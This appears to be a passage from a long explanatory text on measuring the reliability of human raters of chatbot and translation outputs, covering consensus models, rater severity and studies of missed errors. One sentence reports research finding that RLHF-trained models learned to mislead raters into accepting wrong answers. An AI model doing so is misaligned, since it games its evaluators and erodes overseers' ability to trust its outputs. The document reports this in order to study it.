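Consensus theory uses agreement between raters to estimate how often each one is right. It assumes that every answer has a correct verdict, that each rater has a fixed chance of reaching it whether the answer is good or bad, and that raters make their mistakes independently. A rater's *d* is twice their chance of being right, minus 1, so it is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two raters, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their *d* values. That product is 0.48 for Ines and Karl, 0.16 for Ines and Petra,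 and 0.12 for Karl and Petra. Ines's *d* squared is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64, so her *d* is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. By the same method, Karl is right 80% of the time and Petra 60%.

The estimates also give a better way to combine votes than taking the majority. Suppose Ines calls an answer faulty and the other two raters accept it. If the answer is faulty, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.072. If it is acceptable, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.048. When faulty and acceptable answers are equally common, this one has a 60% probability of being faulty, so Ines's verdict is more likely to be right than the majority's.

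*Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) tested the theory on elbow X-rays, with follow-up data as an independent check on the diagnoses. When raters were highly competent, the method accurately recovered both the diagnoses and the raters' competence. In 1,200 simulated datasets, it also performed fairly well when raters leaned towards one diagnosis. The need for highly competent raters is a demanding condition for chatbots, because a developer is trying to find out whether the raters are competent.

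The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more flexible method in 1979, which allows for a rater being good at recognising one kind of case and bad at another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference data. It estimates nine probabilities for each rater, covering how often the rater answers "A", "tie" or "B" when the true preference is A, a tie or B. A rater who avoids choosing a side will have a high probability of answering "tie" whatever the true preference is.

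Neither the true preferences nor the raters' tables are known at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. It uses the current tables and the votes to calculate how probable each true preference is for each comparison. Then it uses those probabilities in place of an answer key to recalculate every rater's table. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. A rater's reliability is the average of their three probabilities of answering correctly.

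Huang and colleagues then use raters' reliability in training. Their method gives a comparison more weight the more strongly the reliable raters agree on it, whereas most methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. An evenly split comparison still has a weight of one half. They report that models trained this way did better than models trained by standard methods. Even plain majority voting helps somewhat. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

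Like a majority vote, all these methods fail when raters share a mistake. If most raters prefer the friendlier answer even though it gives the wrong income limit, the methods will tend to treat that answer as the true preference and mark the few raters who checked the limit as unreliable. A developer who then dismissed those few raters, or gave them less weight, would reduce the technical understanding that the pool already had too little of.

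The figures for Ines, Karl and Petra have the same weakness. They would be identical if the three raters were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, because the products of the *d* values would not change. Only the assumption that raters generally do better than chance rules this out. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions, but less so for questions where a wrong answer is more persuasive than the right one.

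Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a true preference exists, which they describe as a statistical summary of varied opinions rather than an objectively correct answer. Under this definition, a low reliability score means that a rater departs from what the pool tends to prefer. This may reflect poor judgement, unusual knowledge or unusual taste.

### Telling cases apart and doing it twice

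It is also possible to ignore other raters and look only at one person's scores. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) argues that expert judgement requires two things: discrimination, meaning that the judge responds differently to different cases, and consistency, meaning that she treats similar cases alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides the first by the lack of the second:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

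Consistency alone doesn't show that a rater can distinguish between answers, because a rater who gives every answer a 4 is perfectly consistent. Using the whole scale isn't enough either, since a rater who scores at random does that but can't reproduce her scores. Suppose two raters, Ruth and Daniel, each score four answers from 1 to 7, then score them again a few weeks later.

| Answer | Ruth, first and second score | Daniel, first and second score |
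|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7 | 5, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Ruth's averages for the four answers are 6.5, 2, 4.5 and 3, and her overall average is 4. The measure of discrimination is based on the distance between each answer's average and 4. The squares of these distances add up to 11.5. Doubling this, because each average rests on two scores, and dividing by 3, one fewer than the number of answers, gives 7.67. The measure of inconsistency is based on the distance between each score and the average for its own answer. The squares of these distances add up to 1, and dividing by 4, the number of repeated pairs, gives 0.25. Ruth's index is 7.67/0.25, or about 31.

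Daniel's overall average is also 4, so comparing averages would show no difference between them. But his discrimination is 1 and his inconsistency is 0.75, so his index is 1.3. Random scoring would tend to produce an index around 1.

The 2003 paper reports two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts. The index requires no answer key or second rater, so it is attractive for work such as judging tone, where a key would be hard to write. But the answers must differ in quality, since even an excellent rater can't discriminate between four equally good ones, and raters must have forgotten their first scores when they score the answers again. The rater Ghafouri and colleagues describe, who gave the same greeting very different scores, would do badly on the index.

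A high index shows that a rater notices some difference between answers and responds to it consistently, but not that the difference matters. Someone who scores answers purely by length will give long ones a 7 and short ones a 1, and will do the same next month. Because her inconsistency is zero, her index has no upper limit, and she beats Ruth without reading the answers. The 2003 paper presents the index as only a partial definition of expertise.

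### Separating severity from quality

Two raters can rank the same answers in the same order while one gives consistently lower scores. This tendency to score low is called rater severity. When different raters score different models, a model scored by the harsher rater looks worse than it is.

Test designers have long had to deal with harsh examiners, and one of their tools is the Rasch model. In its basic form it gives the probability that a student answers a question correctly, and this depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The curve is the same one that the Bradley-Terry formula uses for the difference between two rewards. A version called the many-facet Rasch model extends this to scores from raters:

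log[P(c+1)/P(c)] = quality - severity - criterion difficulty - threshold

The left side compares the probability that a rater gives a score of c+1 with the probability that she gives a score of c. Quality describes the answer, and severity describes the rater. Criterion difficulty is included because high scores may be harder to get for, say, relevance than for fluency. The threshold measures how hard it is to get from c to c+1, since going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 3 to 4. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted this form of the model to the scores that three expert and five crowd raters gave to 1,600 summaries.

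Suppose an answer has a quality of 2, the criterion a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 4 to 5 a threshold of 0. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the right side comes to 0.5. The odds of a 5 against a 4 are then about 1.6 to 1, so when she gives one of those two scores, it is a 5 about 62% of the time. For a lenient rater with a severity of -1, the right side is 2.5 and that share rises to 92%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, using many scores to estimate the qualities and severities that best explain them.

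A rater's harshness can be separated from the quality of the outputs only if raters score some of the same outputs. If one rater scores all of model X's answers and another scores all of model Y's, low scores for X could come from a bad model or a harsh rater, and there is no way to calculate which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings for each output and making sure that no group of raters works on material that nobody outside the group scores.

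One reanalysis covered 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including models and human writers. It used separate thresholds for each rater, which also helped identify people who overuse the middle of the scale. Most of the 15 raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient, and three tended to be harsh. One of the harsh raters, Rater 10, also avoided the ends of the scale.

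Before the correction, the model with the highest average score had learned from example summaries, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that Rater 10 was one of the third-place model's raters, so the model's raw average was probably too low.

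No independent evidence confirms that the corrected ranking is right. Many summaries had scores from only one rater. The researchers also had to fit the statistical model separately for each source, because a single model for all of them could not produce usable estimates. Scales from separate fits may not be comparable. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, but it shows that a choice between AI models can depend on which raters happened to score them.

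Severity matters much less for preference data. When one rater compares two answers, her harshness lowers both by the same amount and cancels out.

The model can also misclassify skill as severity. If most answers in a pool contain a small factual error and only one rater notices such errors, her scores will be lower than everyone else's on almost every answer. The model will then rate her as harsh, and the correction will cancel much of the penalty she gave for the errors. If only a few answers contain errors, her low scores will stand out from the model's predictions, and a supervisor could look at those answers and ask her why she scored them low.

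Correcting for severity doesn't make crowd raters and experts interchangeable. Cong and colleagues compared their quality estimates from human scores with estimates from seven of the larger language models they had used as judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 when they used the scores of all eight human raters and 0.69 when they used only the three experts. The crowd raters may have added noise or judged something different, but in either case the quality estimates depended on which raters were included.

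Some newer versions of the many-facet Rasch model estimate how sharply each rater distinguishes between cases, which is closer to a skill than severity is. In an example in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), the rater who distinguished least sharply also had the most erratic biases towards particular cases, with nearly three times the variance of any other rater.

### Reliability and validity

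Test designers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what they meant to measure. Kappa between two raters and the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index assess reliability, but reliable ratings may still be invalid. Ziegler and colleagues' raters, for example, preferred copied sentences, which is an easy preference to apply consistently.

Raters can agree well even when the rating scale is faulty. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments with a hate speech questionnaire that earlier researchers had developed with human raters. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, scoring 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. But a Rasch analysis showed that the threshold for a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for a weaker one, so the five options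 did not work as five steps. The questionnaire's designers had earlier found the same fault in human ratings on the question about genocide and reduced its options from five to two.

Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a bad fit between data and model as a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, rather than as a reason to adjust the model. A bad fit can alert a developer to a validity problem, but to find out whether raters are judging the right thing, the developer still needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a verified fact or a record of what happened to the user.

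Gold items can provide that evidence, and they can test the three skills separately if designed to. If an item only asks whether the answer with the 24,000-dollar limit is acceptable, a rater who approves it may have overlooked the figure, not known the rule or not cared. To test noticing details, the developer could supply the official page and ask the rater to mark every sentence in the answer that conflicts with it. To test technical understanding, the developer could highlight the figure and ask whether it is right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

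To test whether a rater can judge fitness for purpose, the developer could correct the limit, leave out the deadline, and ask the rater what the couple would do after reading the answer. The answer key for this item is harder to write because, although anyone can look up the deadline, someone has to decide whether omitting it makes the answer unacceptable or merely incomplete. A benefits official and an applicant might disagree about that.

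## How well raters notice errors

The case for ordinary raters depends on a careful reader noticing most of the errors in an answer. Researchers can test this by planting errors in answers or by having someone more thoroughly recheck answers that raters have already judged.

Tests of how well raters notice errors can count both misses and false positives. Suppose a rater judges 100 chatbot answers about benefits, and a thorough check later finds that 20 are faulty. Any of those 20 that the rater didn't mark as faulty are misses, and any of the other 80 that the rater did mark as faulty are false positives.

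| | Faulty answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 12 | 76 |
| Rater rejects | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The rater accepted 12 of the 20 faulty answers, a false positive rate of 60%, but she may also have overlooked errors in the answers she rejected. If the 20 answers contain 35 errors and she marked 10, she missed 25, or 71%. For example, a rater who rejects answer B because of its income limit avoids a false positive but may still not have noticed that the deadline is missing.

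### Factual errors and tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowd raters judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group looked for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. The other scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error reduced the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request reduced it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting material in the request, such as an article to be summarised, reduced it much less.

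The raters were paying attention. The researchers sometimes replaced an output with one written for a different request, and raters gave the misplaced output the lower score more than 97% of the time. But factual errors may have had a low weight either because the raters didn't notice them or because they noticed and didn't much mind. The estimate also relies on other crowd raters having found the errors.

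A second experiment gives a better idea of how many errors crowd raters overlook. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often the crowd raters and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the output | Crowd raters | Researchers | Lowest possible false positive rate |
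|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It assumes that the two groups judged comparable outputs and that the crowd raters raised no false alarms. If they did raise any, the true rate would be higher.

The researchers found the most factual errors in assertive outputs, but crowd raters reported the fewest there. Crowd raters also reported more errors in cautious outputs than in normal ones, although the researchers found fewer. The raters seem to have taken hesitation as a sign that something was wrong.

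Lack of specialist knowledge can't explain all the errors that raters miss. A rater only has to compare two texts on the screen to catch an output that misrepresents the request. The researchers found such errors in 19.3% of assertive outputs, and crowd raters found them in 2.6%.

Individual raters may have done somewhat better than the table suggests, because the researchers combined several raters' marks by taking the most common one. If four raters each independently noticed 30% of the faulty outputs, the combined marks would show only about 22%. The researchers' own count is also an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing and put "expert" in quotation marks when describing themselves.

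### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately included errors in some of the answers they used, so they knew where the errors were. They chose 40 general questions and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each, six about 100 words long and six about 50. Some answers were correct. Others had minor factual errors, mostly invented names or wrong numbers, or major ones, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The rest were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji read all the answers and added the required mistakes where GPT-4 had failed to make them.

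Wu and Aji gave the answers in pairs to 377 crowd raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty people whom the study calls experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. They needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no training in the subject of the question. Wu and Aji converted everyone's choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same kind of curve as the Bradley-Terry formula.

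The ratings imply that crowd raters would prefer a correct long answer to a long one with several major errors only about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. The figure is 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had written the answers, which might have helped it, but Claude-1 had not, and its figure is 88%.

Length also affected raters' choices. Crowd raters would choose the long answer with several major errors over a correct answer half as long about 58% of the time. Experts would do so about 31% of the time, although this estimate is less precise because they made far fewer comparisons.

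These crowd raters may not have read the answers carefully. The website made them wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, but most people need nearly a minute to read two 100-word answers. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair. Since the questions required no specialist knowledge, the experts' advantage may have come from effort as much as ability.

### Better-prepared raters

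Both studies used models from 2023 and raters with little or no training for the task. More recent work suggests that better-prepared people also miss many errors.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers check each section of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections that made a claim. They agreed unanimously on 77% of these sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six.

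Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same answers. They sent 834 sections to medical experts for a second opinion, mostly because the first annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. These included 35 sections where the researchers had tried to plant an error but nobody had marked one. In about 70% of the second opinions, the expert found an error in a section that the first annotator had accepted. The reverse happened in less than 3%. The results were similar when fact-checkers compared the sections with published sources.

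The researchers picked sections where they had some reason to suspect an error, so the 70% figure is not the miss rate for medical answers in general. Nearly half of the sections were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them. It is more informative that when the first annotators and the experts disagreed, the annotators had nearly always missed an error rather than raised a false alarm.

Raters can also miss errors in data that researchers use as an answer key. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports factual inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that human annotators had earlier labelled as consistent with their sources. The researchers rechecked the summaries with a language model suggesting where to look. As with Hosking and colleagues' news summaries, the source text contained everything a rater needed to find the errors.

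Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after this training, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions about long texts and from 29.6% to 47.9% on computer programs.

### Carelessness and lack of time

Some raters miss errors because they barely read the output. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports an attempt to have crowd raters judge summaries of long inputs. The researchers screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a deliberately simple and visible attention check. Only 24% of participants passed, although two of the language models the researchers tested did. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowd raters were unsuitable for tasks that combine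 long inputs with subjective judgement.

That result looks very different from the 97% in Hosking and colleagues' study, but their check was probably much easier, because a rater can recognise an answer to the wrong question from its first sentence. A rater who passes such a check has glanced at the output, but may still miss a wrong figure in the middle of it.

Even willing raters often have too little time. Hosking and colleagues told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence to check a pair of outputs for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the rater had to read the request, which might contain a whole news article, read both outputs, and check each for up to ten types of error.

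Proper fact-checking takes far longer. In a trial described in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), an annotator working with full concentration needed more than four hours to check a text of about 400 words and 20 sentences, or about 12 minutes a sentence. The annotator spent most of that time finding evidence, especially when the topic was unfamiliar. At the crowd raters' hourly pay, checking one such text would cost over £50.

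Time pressure therefore explains many missed errors in facts that raters have to look up. It is a weaker explanation for errors missed by the annotators who went through medical answers section by section with sources available. None of these studies tested the effect directly by giving similar raters the same answers with different time limits.

### Length, references and confidence

Raters who can't check everything tend to trust answers that look thorough. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until the outputs became repetitive. Scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). The correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more confident.

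The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of outputs written in complex language and in 25.0% of those written in simple language, so raters had some reason to trust complex language. But raters who trusted an assertive tone would have favoured the outputs with the most errors.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study, shows experienced academics relying on similar cues. Three members of the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They gave credit for depth and for the number of references, even when some references were irrelevant, outdated or impossible to open. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by treating a question about correctness as one about depth. They could disagree sharply, and gave one answer about a train journey the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance.

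In the last round, the researchers replaced the scales with a simpler form for reporting errors and wrote questions about things that did not exist. One question was about what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction, although they knew the purpose of the study.

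Three evaluators are too few to show how common this is, but the case is still useful because the usual excuses for missing errors are weaker here. The evaluators were not anonymous workers paid by the item, and by the last round their main task was to find errors.

### Fatigue

Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed errors, but there is little direct evidence for it. Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the questions and the form differed in each round, so this result doesn't establish that fatigue caused the change.

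Asking raters whether they were tired doesn't settle the matter either, because a tired rater may not know what she overlooked. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a survey of seven people who had scored stories. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed her ratings and two answered "maybe".

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for a broader version of the problem. They hypothesize that prolonged stress or distress at work changes which answers raters prefer, and that the preferences of raters working under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. They present no evidence that this has happened. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that much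 less is known about people who compare answers.

Collecting more labels would not remove such a shift, or other errors that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for traces of strain in the style of publicly available models, though testing some of their predictions requires data that only developers have. To test for missed errors, a developer could more simply place gold items at random points in a work session and compare how many errors raters catch early and late.

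### Not knowing where to look

Some qualities of an answer are easier to judge than others. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a test of language models in Russian for which people scored thousands of answers against detailed criteria. On average, scoring one criterion took just over three minutes and scoring a whole answer took 50. From a survey of 89 annotators, the researchers concluded that the criteria annotators found easiest tended to concern features visible in the text, and that those they considered most important were often the hardest to judge.

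The survey records how difficult the work felt, but people can feel confident and still miss errors. When Wu and Aji asked raters to judge language separately, both the crowd raters and the experts had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes, even though these are among the easiest errors to see.

General reminders to look for errors have had mixed results. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an output for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But when Wu and Aji asked crowd raters to judge accuracy on its own, the raters still gave short answers with several major errors almost the same scores as short correct ones. The results may differ because of the instructions or how hard the raters were trying.

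Pointing raters to a particular passage seems more promising. The people who rechecked the 500 summaries had a language model's suggestions, and Cecil and Freedman's medical experts read comments describing the suspected errors before deciding. Both groups found errors that earlier readers had missed. But they were also different people, so the suggestions and comments may not be the only reason.

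A suggestion can also be wrong. The medical experts rejected about one in ten of the errors that GPT-5 reported in the sections they reviewed, and the people rechecking the summaries sometimes couldn't tell whether a suggested error was real. Highlighting "24,000" in answer B would help a rater notice the figure, but she would still have to work out whether it was the right limit for a couple.

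## How much subject knowledge a rater needs

A careful reader of answer B will notice that the 24,000-dollar income limit could be wrong, but whether she marks it as wrong depends on what she knows or can find out. The fullest evidence on how much this knowledge matters comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared professional and amateur raters for years.

### Translators and crowd raters

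The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems and has people judge the results. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate the leading entries from the 2020 contest, alongside human translations.

The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A translator highlights up to five errors in each passage and gives each one a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A perfect passage scores 0. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. Matters of taste add nothing, and a passage too garbled to analyse scores 25. Suppose a German translation of a page about the heating benefit gives the deadline as 31 August instead of 31 October, phrases one sentence awkwardly and misplaces a harmless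 comma. It scores 5 + 1 + 0.1, or 6.1. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems.

Under the scheme, raters list faults that someone else can check instead of giving a general impression. But changing the rating format could alter the results, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowd raters and a separate group of professionals give simple scores from 0 to 6. The table shows the average scores for some of the translations from English to German, with their rank out of ten.

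| Translation | Professionals | Crowd raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.16 (1st) | 5.31 (1st) |
| Human A | 4.90 (2nd) | 5.20 (2nd) |
| Human, paraphrased | 4.32 (3rd) | 5.04 (5th) |
| Best machine | 3.95 (4th) | 5.11 (3rd) |
| Worst machine | 3.32 (10th) | 4.85 (10th) |

The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. Their best and worst scores were 1.84 points apart, four times the crowd raters' gap of 0.46. For Chinese to English, the professionals again ranked both human translations above the mach
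translations, while crowd raters ranked one of them seventh and gave a machine translation the top score. Professionals who marked errors ranked the systems in much the same order as those who gave simple scores, so the choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the rating method.

Linguists made the paraphrased translation by rewording an existing one as much as they could. Crowd raters ranked it below the output of two machine translation systems. Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. A rater needs a good command of both languages to see that a sentence with a quite different structure still means the same thing.

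The professional translators probably weren't favouring their own trade, since they didn't know which translations came from people and found plenty wrong with those too. From Chinese to English, they took more points off the human translations than off the machine ones for omissions and additions. The human translations still scored better overall, mainly because the machine ones lost almost twice as many points for mistranslation.

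Automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, offer a partial check on the professionals' judgments. On average, the metrics ranked the machines more like the professionals did than like WMT's original raters did. When Freitag and colleagues included human translations, however, the metrics' rankings were closer to those of the original raters. The case for the professionals' view of human translations therefore depends on the errors they marked.

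### Knowing two languages and knowing translation

Crowd raters also accept machine output more readily. Läubli and colleagues describe an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowd raters scored machine translations higher than professionals did, both for fluency and for preserving the meaning, and changed very little when they could correct the text. The study's researchers argued that such raters tend to accept sentences that are hard to repair.

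Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank translations of 299 Chinese sentences. These three researchers were native Chinese speakers working in an English-speaking country. Both groups ranked the human translations above the best machine's, but the gap was almost three times as large among the translators. Among the researchers, it was too small to be statistically significant. With only five raters this is weak evidence, but it suggests that translators know something useful that other bilingual people don't.

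Knowledge was not enough when raters saw too little of the text. In another experiment by Läubli and colleagues, professional translators judged whether a human or a machine translation better preserved the meaning. They chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4% when they saw single sentences, but 37% and 52% when they saw whole documents. In one machine translation, an event was the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who knows no Chinese can catch that inconsistency if they see both sentences.

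The time raters are given also complicates the comparison. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) reports new judgements of English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. One group of raters was in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience. The other was 13 professional translators with relevant degrees, who worked without time pressure and used a more detailed form. The table compares both groups with WMT's own raters. The figures are for one translation of one passage.

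| | WMT's raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors found | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

The in-house evaluators found five times as many errors as WMT's raters, using nearly the same form. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the form. But the in-house evaluators also took more than four times as long. Dividing errors by median time gives 1.1 errors a minute for WMT's raters and 1.4 for the in-house evaluators, so the extra time could account for most of the difference in errors found.

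The comparison between the in-house evaluators and the professional translators is better evidence about the effect of knowledge, although the translators again took longer. Both groups found almost the same number of major errors, and most of the extra errors the translators found were minor. But the groups didn't always mark the same errors, and the evaluators' marks covered only 52% of those the translators found. Careful bilingual raters might be enough for a developer who only needs a rough count of serious errors, but one who wants to correct particular sentences would get quite different instructions from the two groups.

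The better-qualified raters also distinguished more finely between systems. Popov and colleagues compared eight translations, one of them human. The overall scores from WMT's raters left seven of the eight statistically indistinguishable, while the professional translators' scores separated them into seven levels.

### Rating translations in 2026

WMT has since moved towards raters with more training. In its 2025 contest, professional translators used MQM for two language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the other pairs, raters used a simpler version called Error Span Annotation, in which they mark errors as minor or major without categorising them, then score the passage from 0 to 100. These raters included professional translators, linguists, students and bilingual people who had performed well on a crowdsourcing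 platform.

WMT26 (2026) planned to show raters several translations of the same text together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with professional translators working from English to Japanese. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and raters' scores differed less from one another. An error in one translation can draw attention to the same error in another. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the 2026 evaluation had 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems.

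Expert raters no longer always put human translations first. Popov and colleagues' translators rated two machines above the human translation for accuracy, but preferred the human one for fluency. In the 2025 contest, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Zouhar and colleagues' raters gave two of nine machines higher scores than the professional human translation when they saw three versions at once. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on several years of MQM data, concludes that human translations are no longer the best. Freitag and colleagues' finding that human translations were better is therefore out of date, but their finding about raters may now matter more, since the remaining errors are harder to see.

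WMT's raters need language skills more than subject knowledge. Kocmi and colleagues explain that the organisers choose material such as news, social media posts and stories partly so that people without specialist knowledge can judge it. Someone rating a translated patent would also have to understand the invention.

Raters may also come to need less of this knowledge themselves. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an evaluator built on a language model that finds translation errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

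### Facts and omissions in long answers

A rater needs only to know both languages to check a translation's meaning against its source text, but an answer to a question usually has no source to check against. Xu and colleagues studied how experts judge such answers, using questions from two Reddit forums. They hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field and experience working in it, such as teaching. The experts compared pairs of answers, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

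Xu and colleagues then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 by crowd raters for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts cited factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd raters 20 times. The experts gave completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and the crowd raters 6 times. The two groups mentioned ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor for both.

The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, so they had more room to mention everything. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the crowd raters wrote less and still mentioned conciseness and specific details more often than the experts did. The counts also reflect what raters said they considered, and a rater who cites accuracy can still misjudge it.

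WebGPT's crowd raters could consult documents the system had retrieved. They generally judged accuracy by whether those documents supported a statement, so they could check only the parts of an answer that the documents covered.

Omissions are harder still to spot, because there is no sentence to check. A rater can notice that answer B lacks a deadline by comparing it with answer A, which gives one, but this doesn't work if both answers leave it out. A rater can also compare an answer with the question. Xu and colleagues' question about blood clots asked whether the body absorbs them all, how it does so and whether location matters, and any attentive reader can check that an answer covers all three. But when an answer omits something the user didn't know to ask about, the rater has to know it already or find it through research. This is why an expert could notice that both explanations of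 baldness had left out genetics.

Raters may need subject knowledge even to spot contradictions, which seem to require only careful reading. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, one expert noticed that a system had treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. Someone outside the field would read the statements about those states as separate facts.

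### Physicians and laypeople

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is a small study comparing how physicians and laypeople rate medical answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows some of their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

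| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians saw the largest differences in completeness, where ChatGPT led Gemini by 1.2 points, and almost none in logical consistency. All three models wrote coherent answers, but the answers differed in medical accuracy and in whether they left out anything important. The laypeople trusted all three models about equally.

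Afolabi and colleagues conclude that laypeople rated the models as comparably good. This is true of trustworthiness, but less so of clear steps to take and ease of understanding. The laypeople scored ChatGPT 0.7 points above Gemini for clear steps, and their ranking of the models on that score matched the physicians' ranking for accuracy. A developer who used only that score would have chosen the physicians' favourite, but the model laypeople found easiest to understand was the one physicians considered least accurate and least complete.

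The pattern also appeared among ChatGPT's answers, where laypeople tended to find an answer harder to understand if physicians had rated it more complete (a correlation of -0.38). Fuller answers are usually longer and contain more that laypeople find difficult. Laypeople's trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini's answers (0.47), but hardly at all for ChatGPT's (0.03). Each correlation comes from only 30 answers.

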